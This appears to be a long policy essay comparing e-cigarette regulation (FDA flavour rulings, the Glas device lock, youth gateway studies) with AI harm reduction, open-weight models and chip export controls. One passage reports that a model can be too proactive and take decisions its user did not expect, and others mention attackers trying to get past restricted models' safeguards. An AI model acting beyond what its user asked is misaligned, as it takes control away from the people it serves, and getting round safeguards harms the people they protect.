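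### From Juul to the mass denials

The FDA took authority over e-cigarettes in August 2016, when thousands of products were already on sale. It gave companies several years to apply for authorisation and let them keep selling in the meantime. During this period Juul, a small device with a high dose of nicotine and flavours such as mango, became very popular in American schools. In the National Youth Tobacco Survey, the share of high-school students who had vaped in the previous 30 days rose from 11.7 per cent in 2017 to 27.5 per cent in 2019.

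Health groups had sued in 2018 over the delay and won. ACS CAN, the campaigning arm of the American Cancer Society and one of the groups that sued, says the judge found that the delay had contributed to the surge and given manufacturers "a holiday from meeting the obligations of the law". The court-ordered deadline for applications eventually fell in September 2020.

Earlier that year the FDA had begun to act against flavoured cartridges like Juul's, except those in tobacco and menthol flavours. Young people moved to disposable vapes such as Elf Bars, which came in the same flavours and were not a priority under the new policy. The agency concluded that flavour mattered more to young people than the device. The episode also shows that a rule aimed at one type of product can send its users to a close substitute that the rule doesn't cover.

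By the deadline, the FDA had received applications for millions of products. It refused more than 1.2 million flavoured ones, mostly by applying what the courts call the comparative-efficacy standard. A company that wanted to sell a flavoured vape had to show that it helped more smokers to switch or cut down than a tobacco-flavoured vape did. In practice, the company needed a randomised trial or a study that followed users over time, and hardly any applicant had one.

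The reasoning behind this standard is sound, within limits. Suppose a mango vape and a tobacco-flavoured vape help equal numbers of smokers to switch, but the mango one attracts more teenagers. The population is better off with only the tobacco-flavoured vape, however safe vaping may be. The standard now compares the mango vape with the safer alternative to cigarettes that is already available, rather than with cigarettes themselves.

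But a trial that assigns flavours at random may miss one of their benefits. It measures how many smokers switch among those willing to try whichever flavour they get. A smoker who would try a mango vape but never a tobacco-flavoured one may not join the trial.

Two companies challenged the FDA's 2021 refusal to authorize their flavored e-cigarette liquids. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the FDA had told companies what evidence to submit and then demanded something else. Howe reports in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute* that the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this finding on 2 April 2025. The justices held that the refusals were consistent enough with the agency's earlier guidance, though Justice Alito described the FDA as "feeling its way toward a final stance".

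The FDA had told companies that their plans for keeping vapes away from children would be critical, but then did not look at them. In its ruling, the Supreme Court asked the lower court to consider whether that mistake affected the outcome. It declined to decide whether the agency should have consulted the public before adopting the comparative-efficacy standard.

### The Glas decision

The FDA authorised its first fruit-flavoured vapes on 5 May 2026. They are mango and blueberry pods for a device made by Glas, a small company in Los Angeles. The agency also authorised two menthol pods at the same time. Each pod contains 50 milligrams of nicotine per millilitre, two and a half times the English limit.

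Glas ran a randomised study of the kind the FDA asks for, but the study did not show that smokers were significantly more likely to switch or cut down with the fruit and menthol pods than with tobacco flavour. That would normally have been a reason to refuse authorisation under the comparative-efficacy standard. The FDA's *Director's Summary of Glas G2 Electronic Cigarette Products* (2026) says that Glas did not need to show an added benefit for adults, because a lock on the device would keep young people from using it.

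To unlock the device, a buyer downloads a phone app and uses a government ID to prove they are at least 21. The device then works only within about ten metres of that phone. According to the FDA (2026), the app also makes random biometric checks to confirm that the registered person is the one vaping. The lock works much like restricted access to an AI model.

If the lock works, the FDA's argument is sound, because a flavour that attracts no additional young users doesn't need to help additional adults to justify the risk. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on the evidence for the lock, which is limited. Glas tested it on 43 people under 21, and none of them managed to activate the device. But even if 7 per cent of people under 21 could activate it, a group of 43 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

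More important, the test measured whether young people could activate a device themselves, not whether they could use one that an adult had already unlocked. The announcement states that the device will not operate away from the phone, but according to the summary, it locks only after an hour away from the phone. A teenager could use an older friend's vape during that hour, or while sitting next to the friend, unless a biometric check intervened. The FDA acknowledges some remaining risk because the group was small and the conditions were controlled. It restricted the company's advertising and required the company to report on how well the lock keeps young people out.

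The evidence on smokers also has weaknesses. After three months, 12 to 18 per cent of participants, depending on flavour, had switched completely. The FDA compares this with other studies in which fewer than 6 per cent of smokers quit after 6 to 12 months with little or no help. Many people who have quit at three months relapse by twelve, so the comparison is biased in Glas's favour. But the participants had no plans to quit when the study began, which makes the result more impressive. Nearly half of the users cut their smoking by at least half but did not stop, and the benefit to them is uncertain.

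The summary is also inconsistent about the risk of cancer. It puts the lifetime risk from the Glas pods at 286 to 2,000 extra cases per 100,000 users, or 1.4 to 10 per cent of the risk from cigarettes. Those percentages imply 20,000 cases per 100,000 for cigarettes, but the summary gives 10,000, which would make the worst pod's risk 20 per cent of the risk from cigarettes. If cancer were the only harm, using 20 per cent instead of 10 would cut the break-even number for that pod from 9 new users to 4. Even the best Glas pod had a slightly higher estimated risk than the typical vape that the FDA had already authorised (264 cases per 100,000), and the worst pod's risk was more than seven times that of the typical vape.

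According to ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026), an Associated Press report, the FDA's summary of its Glas authorisation is only six pages long and omits the number of smokers in the study. The agency's document on Juul's menthol vapes the year before ran to more than 90 pages and drew on research with 50,000 people. The FDA usually publishes such documents as soon as it authorises a product, but this one appeared more than a month later. The agency had initially rejected the Glas application, and when its scientists approved several flavours in February 2026, a senior official blocked the approval. Ten Democratic senators called the final authorisation "shortsighted and reckless". ACS CAN's *FDA's Authorization of New Flavored E-Cigarette Products Threatens Progress* (2026) also condemned it.

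Bret Koplow, the acting head of the FDA's tobacco centre, called locks of this kind "a potential game changer". He may be right. If the locks stop teenagers from using the devices, adults could have flavours without the youth uptake that led the FDA to refuse so many products. But a controlled test of 43 people is too small to show that they do, and the agency could have asked for a larger trial in ordinary homes first. The FDA has since authorised an updated Juul device with age verification, according to CBS News' *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says* (2026), but only with tobacco and menthol cartridges.

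### Unauthorised products and the August 2026 ruling

Three days after the Glas decision, the FDA began to tolerate, in the sense used earlier, some vapes that it had not authorised. Under guidance issued on 8 May, the FDA (2026) does not intend to prioritise action against certain products while their applications are pending. A flavoured vape qualifies only if the agency has found that the application contains the data needed to judge the product. Products that look like toys or carry cartoon characters generally don't qualify.

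Health groups, paediatricians and parents sued the FDA in July. ACS CAN's *Public Health Groups, Pediatricians and Parents Sue FDA* (2026) sets out their argument that the law doesn't allow companies to sell these products before a scientific review. The tobacco industry is also suing over the backlog. Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule* describes a claim by subsidiaries of Altria and R.J. Reynolds that the FDA takes years longer than the law allows to review their products, while illegal Chinese vapes flood the market. Both complaints have some merit, because a slow review keeps legal alternatives from smokers, and letting companies sell while they wait removes much of the reason for having a review.

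On 19 August 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled against the FDA again, holding that the comparative-efficacy standard was a binding general rule and that the agency should have published a draft and invited public comment before applying it. The court noted that the FDA had refused more than 1.2 million flavoured products and had approved only four by the petitioners' count, or eight with the Glas pods. It did not believe that so many refusals could have rested on the facts of each case. Companies had learned of the standard only when their applications failed, too late to run the studies it required.

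The court cancelled the refusals it was reviewing and sent them back to the FDA, which may adopt the standard again after consulting the public. The ruling doesn't authorise any vapes. It covers only the companies that brought these cases, and they had already dropped their claims about fruit, sweet and dessert flavours. The court did not find that the FDA was wrong about flavours and young people.

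Other judges have sided with the FDA. An earlier Fifth Circuit panel, quoted by the FDA Law Blog, had called the standard "a balancing test, not a ban", though it was ruling on a different law. A week after the August decision, Mealey's *9th Circuit Upholds FDA Ban Of E-Liquid Maker's Flavored Products* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit had found that the agency adopted and applied the standard properly. Until the Supreme Court or the FDA settles the matter, whether a flavoured vape can be sold may depend on where its maker can sue.

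Vaping among American school students has fallen far below its peak. *Tobacco Product Use Among Middle and High School Students*, by Jamal, Park-Lee and colleagues, reports that the share of high-school students who vaped fell from 10.0 per cent in 2023 to 7.8 per cent in 2024. In 2025, according to the FDA's *National Youth Tobacco Survey*, 5.2 per cent of middle- and high-school students combined had vaped in the past 30 days and 1.4 per cent had smoked. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids stresses that the fall in vaping since 2024 was not significant, and that over 40 per cent of the young people who vape do so frequently. Among adults, smoking fell to 9.9 per cent in 2024, and about 7 per cent vaped.

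### What a comparison of the four countries can show

| Country | Where adults can legally buy vapes | Adults who smoke | Young people who vape |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Shops | 10.6% (UK, 2024) | About 7% of ages 11–17 (Great Britain, 2025) |
| New Zealand | Shops | 6.8% daily (2024/25) | 8.7% of ages 14–15, daily (2024) |
| Australia | Pharmacies | 8.3% daily (2022–23) | 9.7% of ages 14–17 (2022–23) |
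| United States | Shops, if the FDA has authorised the product | 9.9% (2024) | 5.2% of middle- and high-school students (2025) |

These figures are a poor basis for ranking the four policies, because the surveys cover different ages and years, and some count only daily use. New Zealand's 8.7 per cent leaves out teenagers who vape only at weekends, while the American 5.2 per cent includes anyone who vaped even once in the past month.

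Smoking also fell in all four countries, but it had been falling in each before e-cigarettes arrived. Taxes, smoking bans and advertising campaigns were also discouraging it. England encouraged smokers to switch to vaping and the United States refused almost every flavoured vape, yet about one adult in ten still smokes in both. This suggests that much of the fall in England could have happened without its vaping policy, or that Americans switched to vapes in spite of the rules.

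The second explanation is plausible because the law often had little effect on what people could buy. Fruit was the most popular flavour among young American vapers in 2024, when the FDA had not authorised any fruit-flavoured vape. By the agency's figures, more than half of these young vapers must have been using an unauthorised product. In Australia, vaping spread fastest while the law required a prescription. Neither country is a good test of what happens when smokers can't get e-cigarettes, because most who wanted them could find them.

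Restrictions have had a much clearer effect on where people get their vapes. In Australia and the United States, many people buy products whose ingredients and strength no regulator has checked. The quitting trials tested regulated e-cigarettes, and Cochrane warns that illegal ones may cause different harms. A regulator who refuses to permit a safer product therefore has to count the harm from illegal versions as well as from the cigarettes people keep smoking.

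## Whether safer AI would displace riskier AI

Most smokers who received e-cigarettes in the trials kept smoking, even though switching would have protected their own health. The person harmed by an AI system is often not the person who chose it, so the person choosing may have little incentive to switch to a safer system, or may have an incentive to use the riskier one.

### Who chooses and who suffers the harm

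A company choosing a coding agent is in a position fairly close to the smoker's, because it pays for much of the damage if the agent deletes a database or leaks customer records. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, points out that banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies need a supplier that documents how it handles data and that they can hold liable. Downloading a model's weights doesn't give them such a supplier. Moonshot has also acknowledged that Kimi K3 can be too proactive when instructions are ambiguous and make decisions the user did not expect, which a careful buyer would want to know.

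But the company cares only about harm it would have to pay for. It will check whether an agent leaks its code, but has little reason to pay more for a model that refuses to write malware for strangers, or for a smaller chance of a catastrophe that would hit everyone. A cautious company may also choose open-weight models. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) reports that these models are more popular in highly regulated industries, presumably because a company can run them on its own machines and keep its data there.

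A lonely teenager who chooses a companion chatbot also bears most of the harm, such as becoming dependent on it or getting bad advice in a crisis. But the teenager may want a riskier chatbot because it always agrees and never ends the conversation. E-cigarettes replace cigarettes only if they deliver enough nicotine. Similarly, a safer chatbot would replace a riskier one only if teenagers still enjoyed talking to it.

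*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on this. It analysed posts from 2023 to early 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run open models on their own computers. Members complained about "paternalistic" safety filters, and many liked "uncensored" versions of models for writing horror stories and for erotic role-play. These enthusiasts put up with a steep learning curve, so they may have little in common with a lonely teenager. Most teenagers will use an app whose maker chooses the model and decides how the companion behaves, so a regulator can influence what teenagers use by dealing with a limited number of companies. But many of those teenagers would otherwise have used no companion at all.

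A government recommendation will not persuade criminals to switch to a safer AI system. Someone who wants help with fraud or hacking has reason to choose the least guarded model that is good enough for the job, since refusals and monitoring get in the way and the harm falls on other people. Restricted access will still stop some careless criminals, who use whichever chatbot is already on their phone and lose their account. Skilled criminals will also consider ability. Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models, so some attackers will try to get past a restricted model's safeguards instead.

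Market share can therefore be a very poor measure of what promotion has achieved. A loosely guarded model might have 1,000 users, ten of whom are criminals who cause 90 per cent of the harm from misuse. If 80 per cent of the other 990 move to a system on which they do a tenth as much harm, the first model loses 79 per cent of its users, but total harm from misuse falls by only about 7 per cent.

### What makes people switch

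The best public evidence on how people choose between models comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to models from many companies. It measures use in tokens, which are pieces of text, each roughly a word, that a model reads or writes. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, handled about 80 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in 2025. Taboga reports average prices from their study of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. Taboga thinks users paid this large premium for reliability, for integration with other software and to avoid the trouble of switching.

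By the middle of 2026, closed models had lost most of that share. Taboga estimates weekly use as follows, in trillions of tokens. The last column is the difference between the first two, and includes smaller companies' closed models as well as open ones.

| Week beginning | All models | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 (64%) | 0.19 |
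| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 (62%) | 2.88 |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 (23%) | 44.81 |

The closed models' share fell sharply in six months, but their use nearly tripled. Their use would have fallen if open models had only taken work away from them. Some displacement probably happened, because closed models would have handled about 36 trillion tokens in that July week if they had kept their 62 per cent share. But this estimate holds only if people would have sent just as many requests at higher prices, and low prices are part of the reason traffic grew. A regulator who made safer AI cheap should expect the same mix of displacement and new use.

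OpenRouter is also an unusual market. Nagle and Yue put it at just under 1 per cent of all use of language models, and its users can switch models easily. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only about 5 per cent of the people who tried a model there, closed or open, were still using it in the twelfth week, though some of the others may have left OpenRouter altogether. A company that has built a coding agent into its own systems has much more to reconfigure if it switches models, including permissions, links to other software and tests written around one model's behaviour.

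Large companies are nonetheless moving to open-weight models. Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, cites figures from the software company Databricks showing that these models' share of business tokens rose from 7.3 per cent in July 2026 to 30.9 per cent in November. In August, Kulp found that such models were still "far from the norm" in business. Both reports can be right, since use was growing fast and a few heavy users can account for a large share of tokens.

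Companies are moving to open models mainly to save money. AT&T runs about 40 per cent of its AI work on open models and plans to reach 70 per cent within a year, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the *Financial Times*. The dating app Tinder expected in January to spend about $1 million on AI in 2026. By July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year, and it began sending some users' requests to open models. Taboga mentions that the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

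*State of AI* (2026) compared models on OpenRouter and found that models priced 10 per cent lower were used only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more. But the more expensive models were often better, which hides the effect of price. Later events suggest that companies do respond to price once a cheaper model is good enough.

The premise that users would switch looks sound for ordinary business use, although in 2026 users were moving towards models that nobody can withdraw once they are released. Businesses might move to a safer agent just as readily if it were cheaper or if insurers and large customers insisted on it. There is little sign that many would switch for the sake of other people's safety.

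### What Amazon's Ergo competes on

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for coding and agents, on 1 December 2026. It pitched Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). A regulator might hope such a model would be a safer substitute for Kimi or DeepSeek.

Amazon (2026) markets Ergo mainly on speed and cost. On the company's own coding test, Ergo took an average of 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo passed 65.4 per cent of the tasks, ahead of Kimi's 58.6 per cent but well behind the 85.3 per cent of Claude Opus 5.5, a restricted model. The twelve benchmarks in Amazon's main comparison all measure how well a model does its work, not whether it refuses malicious requests or resists hijacking.

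Amazon also promises customers "control", meaning they can run Ergo on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data. *Amazon launches Ergo, a cost-effective open-weights AI model* (Paul, 2026) reports that the licence requires users to follow Amazon's acceptable-use policy. But a criminal can ignore that condition, and Amazon cannot take the model back.

If a company replaces Kimi with Ergo, it may gain a supplier it trusts more, but the risk of misuse by others hardly changes, because the weights of both models are public. If it replaces Claude with Ergo to save money, it moves from a model with restricted access to one with open weights. Ergo could still prove safer than its Chinese rivals on tests like those CAISI ran on DeepSeek. Such results would give a regulator a reason to prefer Ergo, which its nationality and price do not provide.

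### Why released weights stay available

Even if every law-abiding user abandoned an open-weight model, a criminal could run it just as well a year later, because weights don't get used up and keeping a copy costs almost nothing. By contrast, when cigarette companies lose customers, they make fewer cigarettes, and people soon smoke the ones already in circulation, so successful displacement shrinks the supply of the riskier product.

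A government could order websites to remove a model, but people who had already downloaded it would still have their copies. Members of r/LocalLLaMA said that enforcement "becomes pointless" once a model is out, and some thought that companies released weights partly to make legislation harder. They also predicted a black market, with people downloading models from less trustworthy sources. They have an interest in regulators believing this, but Australia's trade in illegal vapes makes it plausible.

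The size of the largest models limits this problem. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they need 1.4 terabytes of memory, nearly ninety times as much as a laptop with 16 gigabytes has. Taboga notes that even Moonshot, which developed K3, temporarily stopped taking new subscribers when demand exceeded what it could serve. Most people can use a model of that size only through a hosting company, which can watch for misuse and close accounts. A regulator can still impose duties on these companies after a model is released. But well-funded attackers can rent or buy the hardware themselves, and others can use smaller models.

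Old models also become somewhat less dangerous as people fix the software flaws these models can exploit, but their ability to write a convincing message from somebody's bank will stay useful to scammers for much longer. Safer systems could do more to limit future risky models, because companies spend heavily on training and publish the weights for commercial reasons. A developer that loses its customers to safer systems may decide not to release its next model.

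### Whether riskier AI will come anyway

Harm reduction assumes that the risky activity will continue. For AI, people make this argument most forcefully about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. Someone who disapproves of this work might still take a job protecting it from theft and sabotage, on the grounds that companies will do it anyway and it might as well be secure. The model is needle exchange in Philadelphia, where AIDS activists did not have to approve of heroin to start giving out clean needles in the early 1990s. Needles were illegal there, and many of the activists were arrested.

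The reply is that the companies may press on because they expect others to make the work safe. They declare that they will go ahead regardless, put their own resources into speed and rely on worried outsiders to provide security. If no outsiders did so, the companies would have to choose between slowing down and letting thieves take everything. On this view, the declaration is a threat that works only because people respond to it with harm reduction.

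A simple calculation shows where the two sides part. Let B be what a developer gains by going ahead, L what a disaster would cost the developer, and p the chance of a disaster. The developer goes ahead if B is greater than p × L. Set L at 100, and let security work cut p from 20 per cent to 5 per cent:

- If B is 30, the developer goes ahead with or without the security work, because 30 is more than 20. The work cuts the risk by three quarters.
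- If B is 10, the developer holds back without the work, because 10 is less than 20, and goes ahead with it, because 10 is more than 5. The work raises the risk from this developer from zero to 5 per cent.

The good results of needle exchange do not show which case applies, because companies plan around the staff they can hire, while people who inject heroin rarely plan their habit around the supply of clean needles. But a developer has strong reasons to protect a valuable model from thieves and would pay for much of the security anyway, so one engineer who refuses the job is unlikely to stop anything. The reply is a much stronger argument for a large group of scarce specialists refusing together, which might have some effect.

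Regulators have less justification than engineers for treating the riskier system as inevitable. A government can influence developers' decisions by imposing liability, withholding chips or, as some legislators propose, banning superintelligence. It needs evidence that such restrictions fail before it assumes that the riskier system will be built anyway.

### What restricting chips has done

The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies got round the limits by renting the chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply covered chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China.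 The rule adds up the power of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work between them. Data centres already providing such services have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule could slow releases by Moonshot, a Chinese developer that usually brings out a major model every six months. People familiar with the company told Reuters that the gap could stretch to a year or more if Moonshot lost access to overseas computing power (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Over two years, that would mean at most two major releases instead of four. This forecast comes from unnamed sources a week after the rule took effect, and it depends on Moonshot losing all such access.

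Z.ai is behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. One of Reuters' sources attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Taboga reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with Claude. The claims remain contested. If they are right, the progress of open Chinese models depends partly on access to restricted American ones, and American companies can slow it by guarding their services better.

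Taboga also gives a reason to doubt that distillation can fully copy a leading model. Suppose that at each step of a task the copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of departing from what the original would have done. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one departure is about 63 per cent. After a departure, the copy is in a situation its training examples never covered, and it has not learned how to recover. A copy may therefore do well on short tests and still fail at long jobs. Taboga does not consider this decisive, because the evidence on distillation is still too recent.

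*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". If the accusation is true, earlier restrictions failed to stop Moonshot from building a model close to the frontier. Moonshot also wanted American chips badly enough to break the rules, which suggests that an effective restriction would set it back.

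Developers also adapt. DeepSeek built R1 under export controls, and technical commentators attributed the model's low cost partly to engineering that the controls had made necessary. Z.ai responded to its delay by releasing GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says matches models three or four times as large.

The evidence so far suggests that restriction can delay riskier models but may not prevent them. Delay still helps if people use the time to fix software or improve safety methods. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the chip rule's aim as national security, and the rule was not designed to make AI safer. It slows Chinese developers whether or not their models are safe, and it does not restrict an American open-weight model such as Ergo.

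### When the riskier option also has to be harder to get

Promoting safer AI is most likely to work on its own where the people choosing a system would bear the harm themselves, or where a lower price is enough to persuade them to choose the safer one. Many companies choosing coding agents fit this description. For companion chatbots, a government recommendation will probably do little if the riskier app is more fun to talk to, so a regulator would also have to restrict what such apps may offer to children.

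Promoting a safer system does almost nothing to prevent deliberate misuse unless capable, unguarded models are also hard to get. The same is true of catastrophes that a single reckless developer could cause. As in the earlier example of ten AI systems, the risk then depends mostly on the developer that has not improved, which is likely to be the one least interested in official advice.

Restricting riskier AI can hurt people who mean no harm. One member of r/LocalLLaMA used AI in therapy and needed a local model to protect patients' privacy. Another calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider. A rule that applied only to the most dangerous abilities would not affect most of these users, because they can manage with weaker models.

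The order in which a government acts also matters more for AI than it did for vaping. Britain could spend years encouraging smokers to vape and then ban disposable vapes when too many teenagers took them up. If a government promotes supervised AI first and restricts the release of dangerous weights only if promotion fails, the people it is most worried about may already have copies.

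## The dispute over whether vaping leads young people to smoke

A major worry about young people who vape is that some who would otherwise never have smoked will move on to cigarettes. In the net-harm formula, g is their share of new users. Researchers have disagreed since about 2011 on whether g is large, small or close to zero.

### Three explanations

According to the gateway hypothesis, vaping causes some young people to smoke who otherwise would not have. The idea goes back at least to the 1970s, when researchers noticed that young Americans tended to move from beer or wine to cigarettes or spirits, then to marijuana and then to other illegal drugs. Some suspected that each stage led to the next. Selya (2024), in *The “Gateway” hypothesis*, lists several ways vaping could lead to smoking. A teenager might become dependent on nicotine and look for it in cigarettes, get used to inhaling,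 or come to see smoking as more acceptable.

Common liability is the explanation that the same traits and circumstances lead people to both vape and smoke, so neither causes the other. A teenager who likes taking risks, or whose friends smoke, may try a vape at 14 and a cigarette at 16, but would have tried the cigarette even if they had never vaped.

Under the diversion hypothesis, vaping keeps some young people from smoking because they take up vapes instead. This displacement happens before they have smoked at all.

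| Explanation | Young people who vape | Youth smoking in the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Smoke more often than similar young people who don't vape | Higher than it would be without e-cigarettes |
| Common liability | Smoke as often as similar young people who don't vape | The same as it would be without e-cigarettes |
| Diversion | Smoke less often than similar young people who don't vape | Lower than it would be without e-cigarettes |

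More than one of these can be true at once, since vaping may draw one teenager towards cigarettes and keep another away. They are also hard to test, because researchers can't easily tell which young people are "similar" and can't observe a world without e-cigarettes.

### What happens to young people who vape

Most of the evidence comes from cohort studies, in which researchers find teenagers who have never smoked, record which of them vape, and ask a year or more later who has started smoking. In one study of students in California and Connecticut, 15.1 per cent of those who had vaped went on to try smoking, compared with 4.4 per cent of those who hadn't. In a national American study, the figures were 27.5 and 2.4 per cent.

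Researchers usually report such gaps as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The vapers in California and Connecticut were 3.4 times as likely to try smoking, and their odds of doing so were 3.9 times as high. The two measures are close when the event is rare and differ more as it becomes more common.

Golder, Hartwell and colleagues (2025), in *Vaping and harm in young people*, collected 56 reviews of the harms of vaping to people under 25. Twenty-one were systematic reviews of whether young vapers start smoking, and all found that they do so more often than young people who don't vape. The odds ratios ranged from 1.5 to 26, but most were around three. In their abstract, they say that this supports a causal relationship. In their discussion, they acknowledge that definitive evidence of causation doesn't yet exist, and they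 recommend limits on selling and marketing vapes to young people as a precaution.

The agreement among the 21 reviews is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many of them summarise the same data. Together they cite 323 studies, but only 90 once duplicates are removed. Golder and colleagues also rated 53 of the 56 reviews as low or critically low in quality, though they point out that the rating scale gives most reviews a poor mark, often because the reviewers didn't list the studies they had left out.

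Still, hardly anyone disputes that vaping and smoking are associated among young people, and the argument is over why. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to umbrella review looking at youth vaping*, the statistician Kevin McConway explained that a tendency to take risks could lead some young people both to vape and to smoke, which would also produce a consistent link across studies. Ann McNeill, who co-led the review behind Public Health England's "95% less harmful" claim, objected to the word "causal" for the same reason.

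### How a shared trait can produce a threefold link

McConway is describing confounding, in which a third factor influences two things and so makes them look connected. Suppose 240 of every 1,000 teenagers are risk-takers. Two thirds of the risk-takers vape, compared with about one in twenty of the others. A quarter of the risk-takers and one in twenty of the others later smoke, and vaping has no effect on smoking in either group.

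| | Vape | Of these, later smoke | Don't vape | Of these, later smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 risk-takers | 160 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| 760 others | 40 | 2 | 720 | 36 |
| All 1,000 | 200 | 42 (21%) | 800 | 56 (7%) |

More than a fifth of the vapers end up smoking, exactly three times the rate among non-vapers, even though nobody smokes because of vaping (g is zero).

The association doesn't rule out diversion either. Golder and colleagues argue that it counts against diversion, because diversion would make vapers less likely to smoke than non-vapers. But if vaping halved every vaper's chance of smoking in this example, 10.5 per cent of vapers would smoke, compared with 7 per cent of non-vapers. The cohort studies would still find that vapers are more likely to smoke, even though vaping was protecting young people from smoking.

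Researchers try to remove confounding by comparing vapers with non-vapers who have the same traits. If they could identify every risk-taker in the example, the link would disappear. But suppose their questionnaire records half of the risk-takers as low-risk. Among the teenagers recorded as low-risk, about 18 per cent of vapers and 6 per cent of non-vapers would go on to smoke, so vapers would still be three times as likely to smoke after the adjustment.

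The same error may explain a finding that seems to support the gateway effect. *Electronic cigarettes and subsequent cigarette smoking in young people* (Begh, Conde and colleagues, 2025) found nine studies that tested whether the link depends on how inclined a teenager already was to smoke. In seven of them, the link was strongest among those who seemed least inclined. In one American study, vaping was associated with 4.6 times the odds of smoking among teenagers who did not intend to smoke, but only 1.6 times among those who did, and the second result was not statistically significant. Vaping may lead teenagers who had no interest in cigarettes to smoke. Or the vapers classed as low-risk may include many teenagers whose inclination to smoke the survey missed, as in the example.

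### Selya's case for common liability

Arielle Selya works for Pinney Associates, a consultancy that has advised the vape maker Juul Labs. Selya mainly argues that the link between vaping and later smoking shrinks as researchers account for more shared traits. One review counted 34 traits and circumstances associated with both vaping and smoking, but most cohort studies adjust for between 5 and 14 of them.

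The clearest example is a study by Sun and colleagues, which used a large American survey. When the researchers adjusted only for background factors such as age and sex, teenagers who had vaped had 4.07 times the odds of later smoking. Adjusting for the tobacco use of family and friends as well reduced this to 2.28. Also adjusting for openness to smoking and for use of alcohol, marijuana and other tobacco products reduced it to 1.35, with a margin of error from 0.84 to 2.16.

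Those figures come from the last of five periods that Sun and colleagues studied. Begh and colleagues give the results for all five. In the first three, the fully adjusted odds ratio was between 2.09 and 2.25 and statistically significant. Even in the last period, the margin of error includes a doubling of the odds. Full adjustment may also hide part of the effect that researchers are looking for, because it compares only teenagers who are equally open to smoking, and vaping may itself make them more open to it.

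A different method gave less support to common liability. Researchers at Ohio State University matched vapers with non-vapers who had similar risk factors at the start, including impulsivity, alcohol and marijuana use, and their parents' education and smoking. The vapers were still nearly three times as likely to smoke, according to the Ohio State College of Public Health's *Vaping could nearly triple the chance of smoking in teens* (2020). This shows that the link doesn't always fade when researchers account for shared traits, but it doesn't prove causation, because matching can balance only the traits that researchers have measured.

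Selya also points out that the link runs in both directions. In a British study, 14-year-olds who vaped were more likely to smoke at 17, and those who smoked were more likely to vape at 17, by about the same amount. Common liability predicts this pattern, because a shared trait should connect the two habits whichever comes first. But a two-way link doesn't rule out a gateway effect, since each product could also lead some people to the other.

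Other results fit both explanations. Medical Economics (2025) describes a study that compared three generations of British teenagers and used known risk factors to estimate each teenager's chance of smoking at least weekly. Young vapers had a high chance of smoking, although smoking had become much rarer among teenagers overall. Selya, in *Will "third of UK teenagers who vape... go on to start smoking"?*, calls the results "a Rorschach test". Vaping may have undone decades of progress for these teenagers, or smoking may have persisted mainly among the kind of teenager who now also vapes. The study did not establish causation.

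### Evidence from whole populations

Some researchers compare places or periods in which e-cigarettes were easier or harder to get, rather than following individuals. They ask whether smoking among young people was higher or lower than expected. These studies measure the combined effect of any gateway into smoking and any diversion away from it, which is closer to what a regulator needs to know.

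Begh and colleagues reviewed 126 studies of people aged 29 and under, including 21 on the availability of e-cigarettes whose results they could classify:

| Where e-cigarettes were easier to get | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Significantly less smoking | 12 |
| Less smoking, but not significantly | 3 |
| No clear difference | 2 |
| More smoking, but not significantly | 2 |
| Significantly more smoking | 2 |

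On balance, this evidence favours the view that vaping diverts young people from smoking. The effects were typically one or two percentage points, too small to transform youth smoking but enough to affect many thousands of people in a large country. Studies with fewer flaws were also more likely to find less smoking. But Begh and colleagues rated the certainty of all this evidence as very low, so the true effect may well be substantially different.

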